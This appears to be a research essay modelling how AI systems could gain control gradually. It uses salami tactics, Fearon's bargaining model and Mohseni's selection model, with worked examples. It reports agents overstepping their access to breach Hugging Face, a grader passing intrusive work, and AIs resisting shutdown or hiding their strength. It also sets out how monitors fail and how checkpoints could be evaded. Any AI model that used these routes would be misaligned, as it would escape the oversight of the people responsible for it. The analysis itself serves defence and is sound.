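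This reply suggests that a patient AI could avoid much of the problem by acting slowly. It would face the full trade-off only when it had to act soon, perhaps because its developer was about to replace it. An AI might also face a milder trade-off than states do. A more recent article in War on the Rocks attributes US Cyber Command's slowness to an organization built around patience, not to the technology. An AI would not have to wait weeks for an approval chain. OpenAI's agents spread quickly through Hugging Face's servers, but they lost that access within days.

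### How an AI could reinvest what it gains

Money can buy computing power, which can do work that earns more money. Suppose an agent secretly earns $110 each month for every $100 it spends on computing time, and reinvests it all. If nobody interferes, its fund roughly triples in a year. With a 15 percent chance each month that someone freezes the account, the fund shrinks on average, since 1.10 × 0.85 is less than 1. It grows only if the monthly risk stays below about 9 percent. Competition may also reduce the profit as the fund grows, because the best-paid work runs out first.

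Access can lead to more access. A single administrator account may reveal passwords for other systems, and OpenAI's agents used a flaw in one internal service to reach the internet and then Hugging Face. Their gains decayed when OpenAI revoked their credentials, but the agents could still find flaws and soon had a new route to the internet.

| Gain | How it could produce more | What erodes it | What a successor might inherit |
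|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Buys computing time and services | Spending, frozen accounts | The balance, if the successor can find it |
| Access | Reveals passwords and other systems | Password changes, patches | Keys and code left in storage |
| Computing power | Runs more copies | Budget reviews, shutdown | The whole budget, if the company reassigns it |
| Trust | Brings lighter review and wider permissions | One exposed deception | The product's reputation |
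| Information | Shows where defenses are weak | Changes that make it outdated | Any notes that survive |

Average growth can also be misleading when losses come all at once. Suppose that each period an AI has a 70 percent chance of growing its holdings by half and a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Average holdings across many such AIs would grow by 5 percent a period (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), but after 20 periods only about one in 1,250 would have anything left. Those are poor odds for a single AI, but a company running many thousands of agents might have to worry about the few that survived.

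### AI research that speeds up AI research

The most powerful form of reinvestment would be using AI to improve AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence of this, because METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

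The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

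Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. He adds that a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old pace could explain the public models alone, but that steady acceleration is the better explanation once unreleased models are included.

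Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers must be getting. Progress in AI comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only the software side has accelerated, it must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. Software research in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

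research output = √(labor × experimental computing power).

With a fixed supply of computing power, doubling output takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Working faster also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies research labor by about ten, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report.

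Even if the pace of progress doubles, it may not keep rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. Suppose one step forward in capability quadruples research labor but only doubles total effort, because computing power stays fixed. If the next step requires 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it takes three quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. If it requires 2.5 times as much, it takes 25 percent longer, and progress slows even though AI is doing far more of the work.

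Davidson considers the first stage much stronger than he had thought and the other two somewhat stronger. Progress has already roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, which rules out the view that computing power strictly limits the pace. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and Davidson is unsure whether progress will accelerate further.

The gains also vary by type of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. In METR's original test, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities are still improving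 exponentially now that METR has added much longer tasks. Models remain weaker at judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers automatically, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

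This unevenness matters for salami tactics because an AI could become very good at making small gains before it became good at judging which ones people would tolerate. Finding a flaw in a server is a checkable task, and AI is improving at it quickly. Guessing how much a company's managers will tolerate takes judgment, and an AI that guessed wrong could lose everything it had gained.

### Which AI benefits from the growth

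Faster research at Anthropic produces a better successor sooner, but it doesn't improve a model that has already been released. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, the newest model will be able to handle tasks eight times as long as a model from a year earlier can. The older model might still have its accounts and its users' trust, but the developer could use the newer model to look for what the older one had done. General progress in AI therefore raises d for a particular model, at least if the developer uses its best systems as monitors.

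A developer's gains can also help its rivals. Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other developers, which implies that a developer can lose its lead if such information gets out. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, it estimated an acceleration of 1.4 times. METR suggests that the gap between this figure and Anthropic's may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks, so the figures don't establish how far Anthropic is pulling ahead. If every developer's systems improve at the same rate, none gains an advantage over the others.

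An AI campaign could still compound across generations if each model passed on enough of what it had gained. In the model above, with k = 0.35 and d = 0.3, holdings grow by about 22 percent over four periods before counting new slices. If the developer replaces the AI every four periods, each successor must inherit more than 82 percent of the holdings for growth to continue without limit. If each inherits 70 percent, holdings eventually cycle between about 20 just after a replacement and 29 just before the next one.

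Each generation of AI may pass on a tendency to the next, rather than a stock of assets. EleutherAI, a research group known for open-source language models, has modeled this possibility by dividing the AI labor that builds future AI into two pools. Cooperative labor produces successors that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative labor produces ones that are harder to oversee. Each pool tends to reproduce itself, but cooperative labor also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers find and fix some of the misbehavior with help from the cooperative pool.

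In the central case, the uncooperative share levels off at about 25 percent. It stays just under 10 percent if leakage is half as large as EleutherAI estimates, if uncooperative systems reproduce about 30 percent less effectively than cooperative ones, or if detection and repair work three to six times as well. The share moves toward takeover if leakage is higher or if uncooperative systems find especially effective ways to grow. On the median failing path, it passes 20 percent about 1.4 years after AI labor equals human labor, when AI contributes ten times as much labor as people do. On the fastest failing paths, this takes about five months.

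The central case assumes that, apart from leakage, neither pool reproduces better than the other. One reason is the strategy-stealing assumption, that either side can copy whatever the other does to turn resources into successors. The researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that uncooperative systems will probably spread better. EleutherAI tests a wide range of advantages for each pool but has no strong evidence for either. It also assumes that all misbehavior propagates itself, which isn't true of today's systems. If only a fraction does, the uncooperative pool stays small.

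EleutherAI finds that observed misbehavior usually rises with actual misbehavior, but that every safe path has an unsafe one that looks almost the same. The 25 percent figure is best read as showing how sensitive the outcome is to small changes in these rates.

### What makes gains level off

Other actors respond to a growing advantage. The Philippines moved closer to the United States as China's position at Scarborough Shoal improved, and companies that fear a dominant AI supplier can sign with its competitors. Constant competition among cyber forces may settle into a balance with no winner, and another Lawfare article considers persistent engagement in terms of such equilibria. Public backlash can also limit an advantage. Because of these reactions, d rises with A instead of staying constant.

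Suppose d starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.01 for each unit of advantage, while k stays at 0.35 and g at 1. The expander's gains compound at first because k is well above d. By the time A reaches 20, d has risen to 0.4, and the net loss of 5 percent of A, or 1 unit, cancels the new slice. A campaign whose gains compound at first can therefore level off if others notice the growth and respond to it.

Patching has a similar effect when it removes a whole class of opportunities. Closing one stolen account lowers A once, but fixing the flaw that let the AI steal it also lowers k, because the AI can no longer use that method to turn one foothold into the next. However, AI systems that are getting better at finding flaws will open some new routes while people close old ones, and a defender has to apply a fix everywhere the flaw occurs.

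Physical limits work more slowly but are harder to evade. In Cotra's formula, speeding up research tenfold through labor alone would take a hundred times as much labor. More chips would help, but a chip factory takes years to build, and a large data center draws too much electricity to hide easily. An AI that depends on stolen computing time is even more limited, because the computers' owners are likely to notice when their own work slows down. These limits apply least to gains that need little hardware, such as passwords, private information and a manager's trust.

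Decay could also fall as the expander grows, if it uses its gains to weaken the people or systems that would take them back. Suppose d starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.01 for each unit of advantage, with k at 0.35 and g at 0.5. An expander starting from nothing levels off at an advantage of 5. But if luck lifts it above 10, its gains exceed its losses and its advantage grows without limit. Before that happens, the defender might see years of stability and mistake them for proof that the situation is under control.

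### When the monitors come from the same population

Mohseni derives a tipping point of this kind for a population of AI systems. The argument requires only that variants which keep more resources spread faster, so it applies even if no AI has a plan.

| Symbol | Meaning in Mohseni's selection model |
|---|---|
| x_a | Share of resources that an aligned variant leaves to people |
| q | Chance that monitors detect a misaligned variant |
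| q₀ | That chance when every monitor is aligned |
| σ | Fraction of its resources that a detected variant loses |
| z | Misaligned variants' share of the AI population |

An aligned variant keeps 1 − x_a of its resources. A misaligned variant leaves nothing to people, but it loses σq on average to sanctions and keeps 1 − σq. Misaligned variants therefore spread when

σq < x_a.

If aligned variants leave 20 percent of their resources to people and there are no sanctions, a misaligned variant grows 25 percent faster in each generation (1/0.8 = 1.25). Starting at 5 percent of the population, it would pass half by the fourteenth generation. If monitors catch 80 percent of misaligned variants and those caught lose half their resources, the average loss is 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). That is twice what aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants die out.

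Now suppose that developers draw the monitors from the same AI population. As misaligned variants spread, more of the monitors are misaligned too, and those monitors don't report them. The chance of detection falls to q₀(1 − z). Setting the average loss equal to x_a gives the tipping point:

z = 1 − x_a/(σq₀) = 1 − 0.2/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5.

| Misaligned share z | Chance of detection | Average loss to sanctions | Loss to aligned variants | Misaligned share then |
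|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.20 | Falls |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.20 | Falls |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Stays the same |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | Rises |

The monitors correct the problem while the misaligned share is below one half, but a larger share disables them. If more capable systems become better at hiding and q₀ drops from 0.8 to 0.5, this tipping point falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. If q₀ drops to 0.4, even a single misaligned variant can start to spread.

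Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. Even a partial change can help a lot. If half the monitors are outsiders that detect misaligned variants 80 percent of the time, regardless of the misaligned share, the overall chance of detection is 0.8(1 − 0.5z). The average loss then stays above 0.2 for any misaligned share below 100 percent, so the tipping point disappears.

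It may be hard to tell which monitors are outsiders. METR did much of its analysis of the Hugging Face attack with a model that had taken part in the attack, while Hugging Face used a model from another developer. Using another developer's model is safer, but the two developers may train on similar data and reward similar behavior, so their models could share some blind spots.

The formula may also be too pessimistic about misaligned monitors because it assumes they all protect one another. Misaligned systems with conflicting goals might report each other to remove a competitor. They might also falsely accuse aligned systems, which would make sanctions less useful.

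The assumption about what spreads is more debatable. At present, developers choose which models to copy and which to retire, and customers choose which to use, so animal breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection. Mohseni counts these choices as sanctions when they hurt misaligned variants. But they can also help those variants if a developer keeps whichever model scores highest without checking how it got its score. For example, OpenAI's grader marked research correct despite the intrusion behind it.

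In Mohseni's illustrative path toward more capable AI, people fall below their old standard of living sooner when selection is faster, and sooner still without sanctions. They stay above it longer if evaluations keep pace with the systems they test. One generous AI in the population doesn't prevent the decline. Systems that give less away keep more to grow with, so as long as any insufficiently aligned system has resources, people's share eventually falls to their old standard of living or below.

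## Turning accumulated gains into final control

A defender tolerates small steps because what it keeps after each one is worth more than what it could expect from fighting, but the final step leaves it too little to justify holding back. For example, a company that lets an AI agent keep a larger computing budget can still switch the agent off later, so it has a reason to avoid a conflict now. It loses that reason if the agent's next step would disable the off switch. In this last-slice problem, an expander that has avoided resistance for years must eventually take whatever makes resistance possible, and a defender that sees this coming should fight first.

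Maass's inequality, r > v(i + xR), shows how hard the last slice is to take. In the earlier example, the defender lost 3 by retaliating and had a 40 percent chance of reversing the slice. If the last slice is worth 50 and the defender would have nothing left to lose afterwards, the defender would accept it only if the chance of reversal fell below 6 percent or the loss from retaliating rose above 20. The earlier slices must therefore weaken the defender's means of reversing the last one, or make using them ruinous.

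### How a defender can concede to the end

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) showed how an expander can take everything without a war. In his model, two states divide a territory over many rounds. Each round, the expander takes what it wants, and the defender either accepts the new division or goes to war, which eliminates the loser. The expander's chance of winning a war depends on what it held in the previous round, because it has not yet had time to exploit what it just took.

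| Symbol | Meaning in Fearon's model |
|---|---|
| x | Share of the territory that the expander holds |
| p(x) | Expander's chance of winning a war when it holds x |
| δ | Weight that both sides give to the next round relative to this one |
| c | Cost of a war to each side (equal here for simplicity) |

Holding the whole territory for one round is worth 1, so holding it forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). If the defender values every part of the territory equally, it accepts a move from x to y when

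(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c ≤ (1 − y) + δ[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c].

The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is the value of one more peaceful round with what remains, followed by a war from a weaker position.

In the simplest case, the expander's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and the most it can take each round without a war is c(1 − δ)². With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, that is 1 percent of the territory. When the expander holds half, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the defender. Conceding 1 percent is worth 0.49 + 0.9 × (4.9 − 1), which is also 4, so the defender gains nothing by fighting in this round or the ones that follow.

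After 40 rounds the expander holds 90 percent, which reduces the value of fighting for the defender to 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. The defender now does no better by fighting than by surrendering everything, and Fearon writes that a state this weak prefers to "go out of business" quietly. The expander can therefore take the remaining tenth in one step, even though this is much more than it took in any earlier round.

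Defenders resist more strongly when a concession affects their future strength. If the territory had no effect on power, the expander in the example could take 10 percent at once instead of 1 percent per round. A more patient defender, with δ = 0.95, would concede only a quarter of a percent. But neither this stronger resistance nor greater patience stops the gradual expansion.

Expansion stops if additional territory adds little military strength. Suppose each extra percentage point of territory raises the expander's chance of victory by only half a point. The expander's share then levels off at 70 percent, because a defender with 30 percent of the territory still has a 40 percent chance of winning and would rather fight than concede more. If each point of territory adds more than a point to the chance of victory, the stronger side eliminates or nearly eliminates the weaker one. For an AI,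 the outcome would similarly depend on how much each gain would help it in an open contest. Access to an old database would probably help very little, while a copy of itself that nobody could find might help a great deal.

### When a sudden shift brings war

These peaceful outcomes depend on power changing smoothly. Fearon illustrates a sudden change with a river between two states. An attack is difficult while each side controls its own bank, but once the expander has a foothold across the river, it can quickly conquer the rest of the other state.

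Let p be the expander's chance of winning now and p⁺ its chance just after a small concession that gives it the foothold. Fearon shows that war follows if two conditions hold. First, the expander must prefer war to living with the present division forever:

p > x + c(1 − δ).

Second, the defender must prefer war to making the concession. If it values every part of the territory equally, this condition simplifies to

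δ(p⁺ − p) > (1 − δ)(p − x) + c(1 − δ)².

Suppose again that δ is 0.9 and c is 1. The expander holds half the territory but has a 65 percent chance of winning a war, which would rise to 85 percent if it crossed the river. It expects 5.5 from war and only 5 from the present division, so it won't accept that division. The defender expects 2.5 from fighting now. If it concedes the far bank, it gets 0.5 this round and a much worse war later, for a total of 0.95, so it fights. It would fight over any crossing that raised the expander's chance of winning by more than about 3 percentage points.

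Both sides would prefer a permanent 60–40 split, worth 6 to the expander and 4 to the defender. But the expander cannot credibly promise to stop at 60 percent once it has crossed the river. This commitment problem is most dangerous when, as here, a concession that looks minor on a map would decide the whole contest.

If an off switch either works or doesn't, it resembles the river, because an AI that openly disabled it would make a sudden gain. People who understood this would have good reason to act first. The AI would do better to make the change gradually, for example by letting people come to depend on it until shutting it down would do them too much harm. It might also make the change in secret. Fearon's model does not allow for this, because both sides in the model always know the odds.

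### Hungary, Germany and Ukraine

Hungary is a clear case of small steps that led to complete control. The Smallholders won 57 percent of the vote in the November 1945 election. The Soviet Union, whose army occupied the country, insisted on a coalition in which the Communists ran the Interior Ministry and therefore the police. In early 1947 the political police said they had uncovered a conspiracy among Smallholder politicians. When parliament refused to lift the immunity of Béla Kovács, the Smallholders' general secretary, Soviet forces arrested him anyway. Prime Minister Ferenc Nagy resigned that May while abroad, under threat of arrest. The Communists absorbed the Social Democrats in 1948, and the 1949 ballot offered only one list of candidates.

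By then the final step required no fighting, because the people who might have resisted no longer had a party, a police force or an army. Soviet occupation may have mattered more than the gradual gains, though. Finland's Communists also held the interior ministry after the war, but the Soviet Union did not occupy the country, and parliament forced the minister out in 1948.

Germany's expansion in the 1930s began with similar success. It sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, annexed Austria in March 1938 and obtained the Sudetenland at Munich that September. Most of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications were in the Sudetenland, so losing it caused the kind of sudden shift that should lead a defender to fight. But Britain and France had made clear that they would not help, and Czechoslovakia gave way. When German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, the Czech army did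 not resist.

Germany's occupation of Prague changed how other defenders saw the campaign, because Hitler could no longer claim to be uniting German speakers. Britain and France promised to defend Poland, and they declared war two days after Germany invaded it in September. Poland fought too, and Fearon lists it among several small states that fought wars they could expect to lose. He suggests that such states may hope for outside help or want to protect a reputation, or that their leaders may have different incentives from their citizens. A defender may therefore fight over the last slice even when the simple model predicts surrender. Germany had gained enough strength to defeat Poland in weeks and France the following year, but it could not defeat the alliance that eventually formed against it.

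Russia's earlier gains helped it less when it moved from taking territory in small pieces to a full invasion in February 2022. Crimea served as the base for its southern offensive, which advanced quickly at first. But Ukraine had spent eight years rebuilding its army with Western training, and it still had a working government and allies that could send weapons. Russian troops withdrew from around Kyiv within six weeks. In Fearon's terms, Russia's share of the territory had risen since 2014, but its chance of winning a war for the rest had not risen to match.

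| Campaign | What the expander held before the last step | What defenders could still do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1945–1949 | The police, with an occupying army behind them | Very little | Takeover without a war |
| Germany, 1936–1939 | Austria and the Czech lands | Form an alliance and mobilize | General war, then defeat |
| Russia, 2014–2022 | Crimea and part of eastern Ukraine | Command an army and receive weapons | Invasion that failed to take the capital |

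Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the kind of gain matters more than its size. The Hungarian Communists controlled the forces their opponents would have needed to resist them. Germany and Russia had taken land but left other defenders able to organize. An AI with a large secret fund might be in Germany's position, while one that ran the systems for detecting and stopping AI misconduct would be closer to the Hungarian Communists.

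### Two routes to control

An AI that seeks what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage finishes with an open confrontation. It prepares for this through small steps, and people see the last step only when they can no longer prevent it.

Sotala argues that an AI could be extremely dangerous without being able to rule the world. He uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a position strong enough to threaten a global catastrophe, meaning ten million deaths or more. An AI that did not surpass people at everything might still reach this position through skill in biological warfare, hacking or manipulation, depending on how good the world's defenses were. It could then make any attempt to shut it down look very dangerous.

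Sotala also imagines many weak, misaligned AIs that each fear a more capable rival. They attack despite poor odds because, as in the discussion of patience, an AI whose chances are falling has no reason to wait. They cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. Such attacks would fail as takeovers, but Sotala warns that the turmoil could weaken institutions and make the next out-of-control system harder to stop.

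An AI might also gain control without any confrontation. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two paths to catastrophe. In the first, AI systems become very good at achieving whatever people can measure, which causes a slow catastrophe. In the second, training produces patterns of behavior that expand their own influence until they dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. Christiano doubts that catastrophe will come from a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

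In a short summary of Christiano's argument, Clarke explains that both paths begin well. People use AI systems ever more widely to enforce laws, run companies and manage factories and logistics, and most people become much richer. The first path is close to gradual disempowerment because it requires no hostile plan. The second is closer to salami tactics, although a pattern can also expand its influence without a plan.

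In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might not be able to take back work they had delegated to AI. He compared a very large AI workforce to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated all the work. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could clearly stop them from taking it back. Eventually, nearly everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose undoing the change.

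On this route, the decisive moment may pass unnoticed. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the important date is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. It might come years before any obvious milestone, such as the deployment of an AI that surpasses people in general ability. In the worked example of Fearon's model, the defender reaches a similar point when it no longer has a reason to fight, even though it still holds a tenth of the territory and would have a 10 percent chance of winning.

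People can lose influence a little at a time, so there may never be a clear last slice to wait for. The two routes can also combine. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. In one scenario, such an AI never escapes or openly disobeys an order. It advises Google on strategy and writes code that secretly sabotages other AI projects, until the company is too powerful for society to stop.

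### What people could hold in reserve

The most direct power people hold in reserve is the ability to shut the system down. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligent AI. It could spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It might also send its code to a foreign government and promise to help that government dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues conclude that people could stop the system only before it became superintelligent.

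Those methods require very high ability, and the AI would have to use them before people noticed. A less capable system could still make shutdown unattractive by becoming hard to replace. People would be able to switch it off, but a hospital or power company that relied on it would object.

Humans may still control the hardware AIs need after losing a usable off switch, because even hidden copies need chips and electricity. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra describes the point at which humans would lose this leverage too. A self-sufficient AI population would have its own mines, factories, chip plants and power stations, with robots to operate them. If a plague killed every human, the AIs could repair their equipment and keep growing. Building this infrastructure would take large, visible investments, so people would have many chances to notice, though they might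 welcome each new factory.

Force is the last resort, and it is awkward to use against software. Data centers often stand in or near cities, so bombing them could kill many civilians. Force also depends on who carries out the order. If AI systems ran much of the police and the army, as in the world Clarke describes, a government might end up like Hungary's Smallholders, who had a parliamentary majority but did not control the police.

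Law can supplement these reserves but not replace them. Mohseni considers laws that would still protect people after they had lost all leverage over AI. Someone would have to enforce these laws. If another AI enforced them, people's protection would depend on how much that AI cared about them. If the legal limits were built into the AI they restrict, they would amount to a form of alignment.

An AI could have reason to attack these reserves even if it had no wish to make people poor. Mohseni analyzes an AI with a limited goal and nearly all the bargaining power, which deals with people who value being able to correct it. Let α be the weight the AI gives to human welfare, ρ the chance that people with full control would correct it, g the value from 0 to 1 that it gets from its own goal, and w the weight people place on control as opposed to consumption. If no amount of consumption could make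 up for losing all control, people are better off than before AI only if

α ≥ ρg/(ρg + w).

With g = 0.8, w = 0.3 and a 50 percent chance of correction, the AI must give human welfare a weight of at least 0.57. If better oversight raises the chance of correction to 90 percent, the minimum weight becomes 0.71. More effective oversight gives the AI more reason to remove it, so the last thing the AI takes might be people's power to correct it, even if they are otherwise comfortable.

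### Why people might act early

If people expect to lose their reserves, they may want to stop AI development while they still can. Mohseni models this choice using two periods, with people and an AI reaching an agreement in the first. People can then keep that agreement by halting the transition to a more capable and independent AI, or let the transition continue and bargain again from a weaker position. They halt it if they expect the second agreement to leave them worse off than the first.

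Suppose people have 40 percent of the resources in the first period and, as in Mohseni's earlier example, their welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share and s is the productivity of the resources they hold.

| Outcome | People's share | Productivity s | People's welfare | AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40% | 3 | 0.70 | 60 |
| Continue without a promise | 10% | 5 | 0.39 | 900 |
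| Continue with a promise that the AI keeps | 30% | 5 | 0.78 | 700 |

People halt because 0.70 is better than 0.39. Both sides would be better off in the third case, and the only obstacle is that nobody can make the AI keep its promise. An AI that cared enough about people would make the promise unnecessary, but in Mohseni's example it would have to be almost perfectly aligned. A moderately aligned AI can even make halting more common, because people who have a good agreement have more to lose by continuing.

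*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the study of war. It considers AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker AIs would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have little to fear from a fight. Between these extremes, a side that expects to become weaker may start a preventive war, as Israel did on a small scale when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The rising side may expect this and strike first.

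Goldstein uses Fearon's model to argue that sudden growth in AI capabilities is the most dangerous kind. Bargaining may keep the peace if AI improves steadily, but a sudden new ability could change the odds of winning a conflict too quickly for any agreement to survive. He also points out that some agreements would themselves shift power, such as an AI accepting an off switch, which would weaken it, or people letting it improve itself, which would strengthen it. Even a small concession on these subjects would affect every later negotiation.

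The history of AI so far gives only limited support to the prediction that people will act early. Fearon's defender and the people in Mohseni's model of halting know how strong the expander is, but the staff who let the OpenAI run continue in June 2026 did not know that agents had taken administrator rights. People can also disagree about whether to halt, and those who profit from continuing may make the decision.

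### Why an AI would hide its strength

If people are willing to halt powerful AI, every powerful AI has a reason to look weak. But Mohseni's result on concealment also requires that highly capable AIs are not too common, because otherwise people would stop trusting systems that looked weak.

Let M be what people gain by continuing with an AI that really is weak, L what they lose on average by continuing with a capable one, and η the chance that an evaluation exposes the concealment. If every capable AI hides, people should continue with systems that look weak only when the share of AIs that are highly capable is at most

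M/(M + (1 − η)L).

With M = 10, L = 40 and η = 0.2, the limit is about 24 percent. Below it, people keep deploying AIs that pass the test, and the test misses most of the ones they would have halted. Above it, they would do better to halt even the AIs that look weak. Raising the chance of exposure to 80 percent raises the limit to 56 percent, because fewer capable systems pass the test.

Strength that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, a drawback of hiding that Mohseni's model leaves out. In Goldstein's account, wars often start because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of everything at stake, and the AI correctly believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning. It would insist on at least 48 percent in any settlement. People who have seen only its weak test results would think they have a 70 percent chance, so they would insist on at least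 56 percent. The demands add up to 104 percent, so no settlement can satisfy both. If people knew their real chance was 40 percent, they would accept anything above 32 percent, which would leave plenty of room for a deal.

An AI that has hidden its strength would have to reveal it convincingly before people who underestimate it act. A demonstration could alarm people into fighting, and a claim alone might look like a bluff. This is a serious problem for an AI that seeks control through open confrontation. Hiding its strength is much less of a disadvantage on the quieter route, where it may never need to show that strength.

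### Whether checkpoints remain

Many people find this scenario too pessimistic because they expect humanity to have several chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out this reasoning formally. A dangerous superintelligent AI would have to pass a series of checkpoints, and people could stop it at each one. They could refuse to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of fully automating the economy, deny it access to weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down if it became threatening.

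Each part of the argument has well-known defenders. The psychologist Steven Pinker responded to the idea of an all-powerful, malevolent computer with "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and coauthors argued that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and chips. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that if an AI tried to destroy people, they would notice and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

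Swoboda and colleagues reply that anyone relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence. It could earn money in financial markets, persuade people to help it, and hack into facilities. Before any shutdown attempt, it could make backups and embed itself so deeply in power grids and financial networks that switching it off would disrupt society. They consider the checkpoint before development more promising, but it requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and to cooperate in not building it. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can mislead. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

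This reply is strong if the AI surpasses people at nearly everything, as Swoboda and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires, but it is weaker for the systems that would first try salami tactics. In July 2026, Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents within days, and OpenAI later stopped using the model that had led the attack. Against such AIs, the later checkpoints still work when people use them.

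Salami tactics pose a different problem for the checkpoints argument, because an expander can divide a checkpoint into steps that each look too small to count as one. Nobody will announce the day the economy becomes fully automated. A government may never decide to give an AI access to weapons, but it may approve an AI for maintenance schedules, then for logistics, and later for choosing which alarms reach an officer.

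Checkpoints can also offer less protection than their number suggests, because they can all fail for the same reason. If each of five checkpoints had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping a dangerous AI, the AI would have about a 3 percent chance of getting past them all. But if half the time people didn't recognize the danger, and so let the AI through every checkpoint, its chance would be at least 50 percent, however many checkpoints there were. An AI that hid its abilities would be trying to cause this kind of shared failure.

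Some checkpoints matter more than others because they protect the rest. People who give an AI a factory can still respond to its next step, but if they let it decide which incidents its human supervisors see, they may never learn about that step.

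## How states have countered salami tactics

Salami tactics work when a defender would lose more by responding than by letting a step stand, so a defender can counter them by changing either loss. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass makes five recommendations, one for each condition that favors an expander. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which the defender yields because it would lose 3 by retaliating and save only 2 on average. Even if that defender did retaliate, the expander would still move if the punishment was below 2.6.

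| Counter-strategy | Quantity it changes | Change in the example | Does the defender retaliate? | When does the expander still move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper, more varied responses | Cost of retaliating, r | 3 to 1.5 | Yes | If the punishment is below 2.6 |
| Faster detection | Chance of reversal, v | 40% to 70% | Yes | If the punishment is below 0.8 |
| Denial in advance | Cost of the step, c | 1 to 7 | No | Never |
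| Visible memory of past steps | Later losses the defender expects, xR | 3 to 6 | Yes | If the punishment is below 2.6 |
| Clear signals about the next step | Later gains the expander expects, xS | 4 to 0 | No | Always, for the slice alone |

A government whose only option is war will usually do nothing when a rival seizes a reef. Maass therefore advises preparing sanctions, cyber operations, precise strikes and faits accomplis against the expander's interests elsewhere. The National Interest's *America Must Prepare for 'Limited War'* similarly argues that American forces should get better at fighting limited wars, because China or Russia could take larger and larger slices if the United States relied on threats of nearly unrestrained war. But a response that is easy for the defender to carry out may also be easy for the expander to bear, which is why the table still gives a level of punishment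 that the expander would accept.

At Baton Rouge and in Crimea, the expander was in control before anyone could organize a response. Good intelligence and fortified positions give the defender more time, make the defender more willing to respond, and reduce how much the expander expects to keep.

Remembering past steps is partly a domestic political problem, because a government has to maintain agreement that a minor loss matters. Maass recommends working out in advance where a series of steps would threaten something vital, and points out how far such a series can go. The United States first wanted free trade on the Mississippi, then took New Orleans and Florida, and eventually drove Spain from Cuba.

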